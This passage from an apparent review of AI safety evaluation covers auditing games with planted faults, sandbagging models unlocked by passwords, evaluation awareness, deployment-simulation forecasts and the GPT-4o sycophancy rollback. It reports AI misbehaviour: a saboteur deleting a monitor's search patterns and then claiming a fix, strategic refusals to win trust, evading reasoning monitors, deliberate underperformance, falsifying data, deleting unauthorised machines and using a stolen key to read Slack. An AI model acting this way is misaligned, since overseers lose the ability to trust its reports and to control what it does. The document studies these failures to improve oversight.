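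The two results also show that reviewers' ratings of an answer can differ widely from how much it helps users. Cell culture is a routine skill that students learn for harmless reasons, and most reviewers would approve advice about it without close scrutiny, yet the models seemed to help most with this task. Advice on choosing DNA for a virus looks more alarming, but the models often got it wrong, and both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. A reviewer without the expertise to spot the errors would have rated some useless answers as dangerous.

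Users can also get help from many answers combined. Participants with access to the models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 900 over the 39 sessions. A reviewer who judges each answer separately could find nothing dangerous in any of them, even if together they taught someone a complete technique. Anthropic's reviewers encountered a version of this problem when red teamers split cyberattacks into pieces that the policy allowed.

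The opposite error occurs when a model can give better answers than its users manage to get from it. In the computer-based trial, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Experts usually write benchmark questions, using the right terms and supplying the relevant details, while a novice may ask a vague question and miss a wrong answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, found a similar gap in a randomised study of self-diagnosis with 1,298 people in Britain. Language models do well on medical benchmarks, but the researchers concluded that people were better off with an online search or their own judgement.

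The same limit applies to accidental harm. The pharmacist in the warfarin case could tell that a double dose for three nights was dangerous, but not how many sons would follow the advice, how many would ring the doctor first, or what they would have done after an ordinary web search. A trial could estimate this, but it would have to use invented patients because giving the answer to real ones would be unethical, and participants may take less care than they would if a parent's life were at stake.

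Ratings remain useful because they are quick and can cover thousands of answers before release. Trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2025 and published in February 2026, while Anthropic released versions 5.1 and 5.2 about ten weeks apart. An eight-week trial would not fit between those releases once recruitment and analysis are included. For most releases, a developer has to rely on ratings and short exercises, and can use trials of older models only as a rough guide to how much those ratings overstate or understate the help a user would get.

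## Planted-fault experiments: whether auditors find a flaw known to be there

A red team that finds 30 faults in a model can't calculate its sensitivity, because nobody knows how many faults it missed. Researchers get round this problem with an auditing game, in which one team plants a fault by training a model to misbehave in a particular way, and another team examines the model without knowing what the fault is. Repeating the game over many models measures the audit's sensitivity directly and, if some models are harmless, its false-positive rate.

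### From human teams to AI auditors

Marks and colleagues ran an early auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four human teams that investigated found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). One technique from the 2025 study was to make the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model that has learnt to conceal something as an assistant may reveal it when writing as someone else.

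A success rate of three out of four is 75%, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%. All four teams examined the same model, so the result concerns a single fault, and all four might have missed a different fault. The game included no harmless models, so it could not measure how often the teams would have reported a fault in one. People who have learnt the answer also can't play again.

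Researchers can repeat an auditing game as often as they like when the auditors are AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent play the same game, and it succeeded in 13% of runs. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent, which builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The two tasks used different measures of success, but the gap suggests that thinking of the right fault is much harder than confirming it.

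### Fourteen faults in 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger set of faulty models, covering 14 faults that included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each fault into copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using either example conversations or invented documents that described the behaviour. The models often disclosed their faults when asked, so the team also trained them not to, using one of two methods. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2). Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses at the fault. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

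The auditor found the fault in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another model to write many fragments of text for the audited model to continue outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or alter a model's internal calculations did less well. One of them, meant to make the model more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it led the model to report faults it didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

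The training method mattered about as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest. On the hardest, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool gained most of its advantage on models that had learnt their fault by being trained to continue documents. A fault that arises naturally may not come from such documents.

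Some faults appear only under one condition. One planted fault made the model give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, while it treated everyone else normally. Few testers would think to include the user's employer in a coverage table, and the auditor rarely found this fault through chat. But when a tool made the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor followed this clue and found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

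The auditor sometimes had good evidence and still drew the wrong conclusion. In one case, it had summaries of conversations in which a model became more and more enthusiastic, which was the planted fault, but it took this for ordinary flattery. A person might have done better, though the study included no human auditors. The study also gives no false-positive rate, since all 56 models were faulty. Allowing ten guesses is generous, because in a real audit somebody would have to check them all.

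### Models that underperform on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports the most discouraging results. A red team prepared two models that deliberately underperformed and three harmless ones. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, simple programs that check a model's internal calculations for signs of deception. In a second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

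Each sandbagging model had a password that restored its full ability, so the red team could prove that the ability was there. One model, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model unless its input began with a certain string. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, Cedar answered 8 without the password and 11, the correct number, with it. Another model, Oak, underperformed only on hacking tasks. Its password was an indent of two spaces, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools.

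| Model | What it was | Team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% (missed) | 96% (caught) |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking tasks | 93% (caught) | 49% (missed) |
| Baobab | Harmless; overused double negatives | 92% (false alarm) | 92% (false alarm) |
| Maple | Harmless; switched languages while reasoning | 91% (false alarm) | 49% (cleared) |
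| Yew | Harmless; a small model padded to look larger | 95% (false alarm) | 95% (false alarm) |

The auditing team caught one of the two sandbagging models in each phase. It also accused all three harmless models in the first phase and two of them in the second. The only model it cleared in the first phase was the other sandbagger, which it recommended for deployment. Its verdict on Oak was correct partly by mistake, since it was more suspicious of Oak's results on reasoning tasks, where Oak was doing its best, than of its results on the hacking tasks. The red team had given some of the models odd habits to attract suspicion, and these caused false alarms both for the auditing team and in the probes. The probes would still have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team didn't rely on them much.

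Training was more effective. Cedar's scores rose sharply after it was trained on a single correct worked answer. The team ran out of time to try this on the hacking tasks, where later analysis suggests it would have caught Oak. But harmless models sometimes improved too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training mainly as a way to remove underperformance, whether or not testers can detect it. For a capability test, removing underperformance is nearly as useful as detecting it, because the developer mostly needs to know what the model can do.

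### Saboteurs that did not hide

Anthropic tested a light version of its own pre-release audit, with better results. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two harmless versions. They did not train the saboteurs to evade auditors. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, scored them and wrote a report on each model. A researcher who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He judged all five correctly, putting the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

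Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost in the overall reports and averages. The harmless versions also misbehaved erratically, so the saboteurs' average scores did not stand out. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. In one, a simulated engineer asked a saboteur to repair a crashing program that monitored models for misbehaviour. The saboteur deleted the patterns that the program searched for and reported that it had fixed the problem.

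Among these games, this is the clearest evidence that a human reader helps, although he relied on a program to choose what to read. He spent at most 24 minutes per model. Taylor and colleagues' blue team spent 48 person-hours per model and did much worse, probably mainly because their red team, unlike the one in this game, tried to fool the auditors.

### From planted faults to real ones

These results come from very few models. An audit that detected only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three in a row 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 78% of harmless models would clear two in a row about as often. Taylor and colleagues state that they cannot estimate detection rates from ten models (five in the main game and five in an easier trial) and a single blue team. Sheshadri and colleagues have far more runs but only 14 faults, and their main results come from a single base model.

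Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, while a natural fault may be more diffuse. Auditors in these experiments also know that someone has probably planted a fault, which keeps them searching and may make them quicker to accuse a harmless model. Before an ordinary release, a reviewer who has found nothing after two hours has less reason to continue.

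Planted faults may also be harder to find than naturally occurring ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained the underperformance directly into the models, so the models did not need to reason in writing about when to underperform. A model that began to sandbag on its own might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods and be even harder to catch. The red team also designed its harmless models to mislead the auditors, which a developer would have no reason to do.

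Even a fairly good audit provides limited reassurance. If an audit has a sensitivity of 58% and never raises a false alarm, a clean result multiplies the odds that the model lacks the fault by 1/0.42, or about 2.4. That figure applies only to the kinds of fault for which somebody has measured the sensitivity. Most of these games involve faults that the model conceals, whereas the chatbot in the warfarin case concealed nothing. A developer could run a similar experiment for ordinary harms by training a copy of its chatbot to recommend double doses and giving it to its usual testers. The developer would then have a measured sensitivity for its reviewers instead of an assumed one, at least for that fault.

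### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural audit can find a fault only if the model shows it during the audit. A model that detects it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave well during the audit and differently elsewhere.

In Apollo Research's sandbagging test, GPT-5.5 showed signs of recognizing the test only when it had a reason to underperform, in 52% of samples, so the set-up probably prompted the recognition. Evaluators can't test for sandbagging without giving the model such a reason, and the reason can reveal the test. The model's near-perfect scores therefore don't show what it would do if it believed high scores could really block its release.

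According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days, two of them with access to its reasoning. Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being evaluated and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model for a similar reason.

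Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes identified real inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the target is fake, the 60 attacks are weaker evidence of what it would do to a real one. But the institute notes that models from other developers have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their instructions.

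Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being evaluated changes its behaviour. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed this awareness and decreased when they added it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a study of open-weight models in which adding or removing statements of awareness had at most small effects. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told they were being evaluated distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but underperformed slightly more.

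*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspecting a test may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. Models that suspect a test also aren't always cautious. In one episode, a model recognised the simulation, reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured the liquid.

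### Reading the model's reasoning

Reviewers who see only a model's actions may mistake a calculated refusal for a sincere one. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs correctly refused an order to release another model without authorisation. In its reasoning, though, it had considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing could build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later.

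The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence. Donnelly and colleagues report that the UK institute compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When the institute asked them after an interaction, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and version 4.6 identified 45.5%. Yet the share of cases in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A reviewer who only searched the reasoning for such remarks would have concluded that awareness had declined. Asking can also mislead, because the question may prompt a suspicion the model did not have while working. In a statement about GPT-5.6 Sol quoted by the news site Forkast, Apollo said that less stated awareness may mean that the model notices fewer tests or that evaluators can see less of what it notices.

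Sometimes the reasoning is visible but hard to interpret. OpenAI found that an experimental model's reasoning about graders became so elaborate during training that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. For GPT-6 Astra, the company used another model to look for cases where reasoning about oversight seemed to lead to good behaviour. It acknowledges that this method depends on interpretation and can't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

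Astra's reasoning also reveals less about its misbehavior than that of earlier models, and Astra can do more tasks without writing any reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning led it to write much less, which occasionally let it evade monitors that read only the reasoning. When OpenAI told it to underperform without being caught, it evaded even monitors built to detect sandbagging. These failures come mostly from tests in which OpenAI encouraged evasion, and the company found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. Even so, OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

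An alternative is to look for awareness of being tested in the model's internal calculations. To test such methods, Donnelly and colleagues planted a visible sign of this awareness in an open model, Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it thought it was being tested, and to leave any mention of the test out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 5.0% of answers to one set of harmful requests and in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation. The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the model's internals with ten probes and two other kinds of tool, without giving the tools any information about its meaning. None did consistently better than chance.

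They consider this an easy case, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. It used the symbol in 99.7% of answers to a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions but in only 0.2% of staged workplace scenarios, which look less like exams. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how to detect a model that recognises a realistic scenario as a test, which is the case that matters most in an audit for sabotage. Until a method succeeds in at least the easy case, a probe that finds no awareness in a new model is weak evidence that the model has none.

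## Comparisons with real use: whether tests predict behaviour after release

Developers can also judge a safety test by what happens after release, but most tests produce no prediction to check. Testers deliberately choose difficult prompts, so the failure rate on them is usually far higher than the rate users will see. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content for 16.9% of OpenAI's difficult prompts in that category, but in only about 14 of every 100,000 real answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method for forecasting the rate in real answers before release.

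### Replaying old conversations

Deployment simulation starts with ChatGPT conversations between users and a model already in service. The researchers choose users' messages at random and delete everything after each one, including the old model's answer. The candidate model then writes its own answer, which the user never sees. Automated graders, each with instructions for one kind of misbehaviour, count the bad answers. If 30 of 100,000 new answers break the rule on hate, the researchers forecast the same rate after release. Once the model is released, the same graders read a sample of its real conversations, and the researchers compare the rate in that sample with the forecast.

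The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded corporate accounts, API use, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts cover only ordinary chat.

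The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence. Most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as the model claiming to have finished work it had not done. The warfarin answer would probably not have counted, because none of the 20 specifically covers unsafe medical advice, though a developer could add a grader for it.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

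OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of its members looked at the real results.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
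| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast in the table correctly predicted a threefold rise, but the last was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. For GPT-5.4, eight of the eleven forecasts for disallowed content were too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release.

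To find the source of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the right ones, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the simulation's errors arose mainly because they generated the answers through different software from the live product, a problem they have since fixed.

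### Comparison with simpler forecasts

The team compared its forecasts with two alternatives. The simpler one assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. The other uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These cover nine of the 20 categories. The team converted scores on these prompts into rates of misbehaviour by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models in each category.

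The researchers registered three hypotheses: that simulation would beat the assumption of no change, that it would beat the Challenging Prompts, and that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about one in 35,000 GPT-5.4 answers. They scored each forecast for the first two hypotheses by

−[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N the number of real answers sampled and K the number that the grader flagged. A lower score means that the real count was less surprising given the forecast.

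The results do not support the first hypothesis. Simulation had the better score in 11 of 20 categories but a slightly worse average (p = 0.66). The average would have favoured simulation if the category for fabricated facts had been excluded. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) later acknowledged that the grader for this category was known to be less precise. But a team that drops a category after seeing the results loses the benefit of having registered its hypotheses beforehand.

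Simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those from the Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team does not treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts forecasts after seeing the results. With the original forecasts from 6 March, the p-value was 0.13.

Simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether a category's real rate would rise or fall. Among categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the Challenging Prompts. The cases came from three releases, two of which the team analysed retrospectively. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts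 in seven.

A developer also can't know before release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 and the Challenging Prompts in 16. Simulation did better on each of these counts, but the evidence is much weaker than 1.3 million conversations might suggest.

### A fault that nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its browser tool to do sums while acting as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues later simulated the model's release by replaying ordinary conversations, and an automated audit of the answers found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. The main advantage of this method is that it can find faults nobody has thought to write a test for.

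Still, this is one fairly common fault, and the team found it in retrospect. The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which fits the third hypothesis. That conclusion depends on the assumption that the audit finds every kind that occurs at least ten times in 700,000 answers. The team could test this by planting a few known faults among the answers.

### Whether the model notices

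A replay begins with a real user's words, so it contains few signs that it is a test. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the samples from two groups of alignment tests.

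The results are less clear for agents. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's work on 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records. Several models had produced those records, so the gap may come from Astra itself as well as from flaws in the simulation. A commenter on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpected changes to files make models suspicious, and that this happens in real use too. Astra received 53% fewer flags for severe misbehaviour than Sol in the simulation. Awareness does not seem to explain this, because Astra received 57% fewer when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model mentioned a test.

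### Simulated tools

Unlike a chat model, a coding agent may delete files or send data, so an unreleased model could do real damage if it repeated old tasks on live systems. OpenAI therefore uses another model to simulate the tools' responses. The simulator can consult the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and some live services with read-only access. To test the simulation, a judge compares the real and simulated versions of a task and tries to pick the real one. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, the figure was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

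Later simulations were somewhat easier to recognise, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. The Sol simulation still correctly predicted that Sol would take more severe unwanted actions than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored Sol's real use inside the company. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran the deletion on three others without asking.

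OpenAI did not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT this way, because by July it had changed its simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates. A company that keeps improving its method will face this problem repeatedly unless it saves a working copy of each old version.

### What people checked

The same graders produce both the forecast and the rate measured after release, so their mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. Suppose 40 in 100,000 answers are harmful and the grader catches half of them. It will count about 20 in the simulation and 20 after release, and the forecast will look perfect even though both figures are half the true rate. If the grader also wrongly flags one in 5,000 harmless answers, each count rises by about 20 and the two still match, although half of the flags are wrong.

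Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, and they report no new human labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives more detail about the monitor for coding agents, which rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. People had labelled 21 real internal transcripts as severity 3, the level for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each, and 97.6% of its ratings were 3 or higher. On 63 borderline transcripts the figure was 69%. With only 21 transcripts, even a perfect score would be compatible with missing 13% of such cases. The real miss rate could be higher still if people had found the transcripts through the monitor's flags.

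OpenAI also tested how the monitor would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they might never have read most cases of a new and severe fault. OpenAI was developing further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for reviewers.

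Human review helped explain the results. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways. OpenAI grouped the flagged cases by situation and action, and after human review these groups covered 86.4% of the flags. Some of the increase came from the model treating existing work as its own, or making changes when the user had only asked a question. A developer can act on findings like these more easily than on an overall rate of misbehaviour.

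### Failures a replay can miss

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably be absent from a simulation of a million, but would happen about ten times in 100 million real ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily, then correcting for the oversampling. This approach and the extrapolation method of Jones and colleagues could both account for rarer failures, but neither would help with a failure that no old conversation can provoke.

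Conversations with an old model may not match what people ask a new one. After a release, users may try harder tasks or connect new tools, and a world event or the start of the school year can also change what they ask. The shift mattered little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which were similar products, but a model with quite different abilities could attract different requests. Rates of misbehaviour also varied considerably from week to week without a new model. In the median category, they varied more during one model's time in service than between a model and its successor, though changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation.

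Determined attackers are harder to account for. A replay uses attacks people wrote against the old model and stops after one answer, whereas a real attacker would read the refusal and try something else. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, but those estimates cover all users, few of whom are skilled attackers. A careful attacker can also opt out of letting OpenAI use their conversations, which keeps those conversations out of the sample.

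### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't replay private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat. Its creators collected a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write a new final answer to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misaligned behaviour with those in real use.

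For the three models in the main study, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prompts at about the same rate as in real use. But a margin that covers 95% of the forecasts is a factor of about 11 in either direction, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 could mean a real rate anywhere from about one to 110.

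The data are old and the conversations are short. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

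An evaluator without private data can therefore use public conversations to find common faults and make rough comparisons, but should not rely on the exact rates. The evaluator also needs a company to check the forecasts against real use. So far, Sheahan and Carroll have made this check only for OpenAI's models, on conversations people had with earlier OpenAI models.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising because Petri stages high-stakes situations, while WildChat is mostly everyday chat. They don't know whether both measure some general quality that makes models safer or Petri's overall scores mostly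 reflect ordinary faults. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Ordinary use and adversarial tests

The Challenging Prompts are a collection of past failures, so even if simulation outperforms them, it does not replace red teaming. OpenAI ran both kinds of test on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and the rates were very different.

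| Test | Unwanted result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of ordinary internal coding tasks | Flag of severity 3 or higher | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Office tasks with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions | Harmful outcome such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Work tasks that a warning or restriction blocks | Attempt to get round it | 64% | 19% |
| Extremely hard hacking tasks with a decoy system nearby | Substantial attack on the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |

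Of these tests, only the replay estimates how often severe misbehaviour occurs in ordinary work, and its rates are based on 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. The replay would have been a poor way to discover that Sol would attack the decoy. If one ordinary task in a million offered a similar opportunity, a sample of 54,218 tasks would have about a 5% chance of including one.

Astra did better than Sol in all four tests, but only the replay flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and access keys. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation gave it permission. A red teamer looking for attacks might not think to test a request about duplicate notifications.

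A developer can combine the two methods to estimate the rate of a failure too rare to show up in a replay. In the warfarin case, testers found a dangerous answer in 12 of 100 attempts. Suppose that in one of every 100,000 real conversations, a user asks how to catch up on a missed dose of a high-risk medicine, and that the model gives dangerous answers to these questions at the same 12% rate. About 120 people in 100 million conversations would then receive a dangerous answer. A replay of 200,000 conversations would contain about two such questions and, most likely, no dangerous answer to either.

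## Case reports: what testing missed and what human review caught

A case report describes one failure in detail, and the organisation responsible usually writes it. A good one explains which check failed and what people did with the warnings they had, which is hard to learn from failure rates. OpenAI had one such failure when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. This was eleven months before the company first tried to forecast a model's behaviour from replayed conversations.

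### A flattering update to GPT-4o

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version was too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, but it also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, many of them for very personal advice.

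OpenAI's review before such a release had four parts. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with personality. Safety tests mostly checked whether the model would help a malicious user, and also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced model designers spent time talking with the model, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users received the update in an A/B test, which compares results from two groups given different versions. OpenAI looked at these users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use.

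The automated tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few testers' impressions. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

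The good A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to enjoy flattery and could have given higher ratings to an update that was more flattering but no more helpful. The update had also added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test partly checked the model against the same signal that had trained it. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

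No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Staff had also discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the review. The only evidence of the fault was the testers' feeling that something was wrong, which they could not yet name.

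The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. He is right about this update, but a general rule also has to allow for false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that one update in ten has a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. An update that made testers uneasy would then have about a 23% chance of a serious fault, so a company that cancelled every such update would be wrong more than three times out of four.

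A 23% chance is still a good reason to spend a few days finding out what the testers have noticed. For example, they could have shown the old and new versions the same bad business plan and compared how much each praised it. If the new version had praised it much more, OpenAI would have had a result to weigh against the A/B test.

OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend, changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. Outsiders learned only from a fuller account later that week that testers had raised concerns before release.

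OpenAI promised to block releases over problems of personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts), even when the only evidence is an imperfect measurement or a tester's judgement. Until then, it had used tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its review and planned an optional phase for volunteers to try some updates early. These changes would probably have caught this fault, but catching the next one that testers can't name will again depend on whether someone takes their unease seriously.

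### An untested change to Grok

GPT-4o's flattery came from training, and OpenAI had a chance to find it before release. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a failure that began outside the model. Its chatbot Grok replies publicly to people who mention it on the social network X. xAI says that it tests a new model before connecting it to the bot and again afterward, and that the second round includes red teaming and checks of how the system prompt works with the kinds of people who use X.

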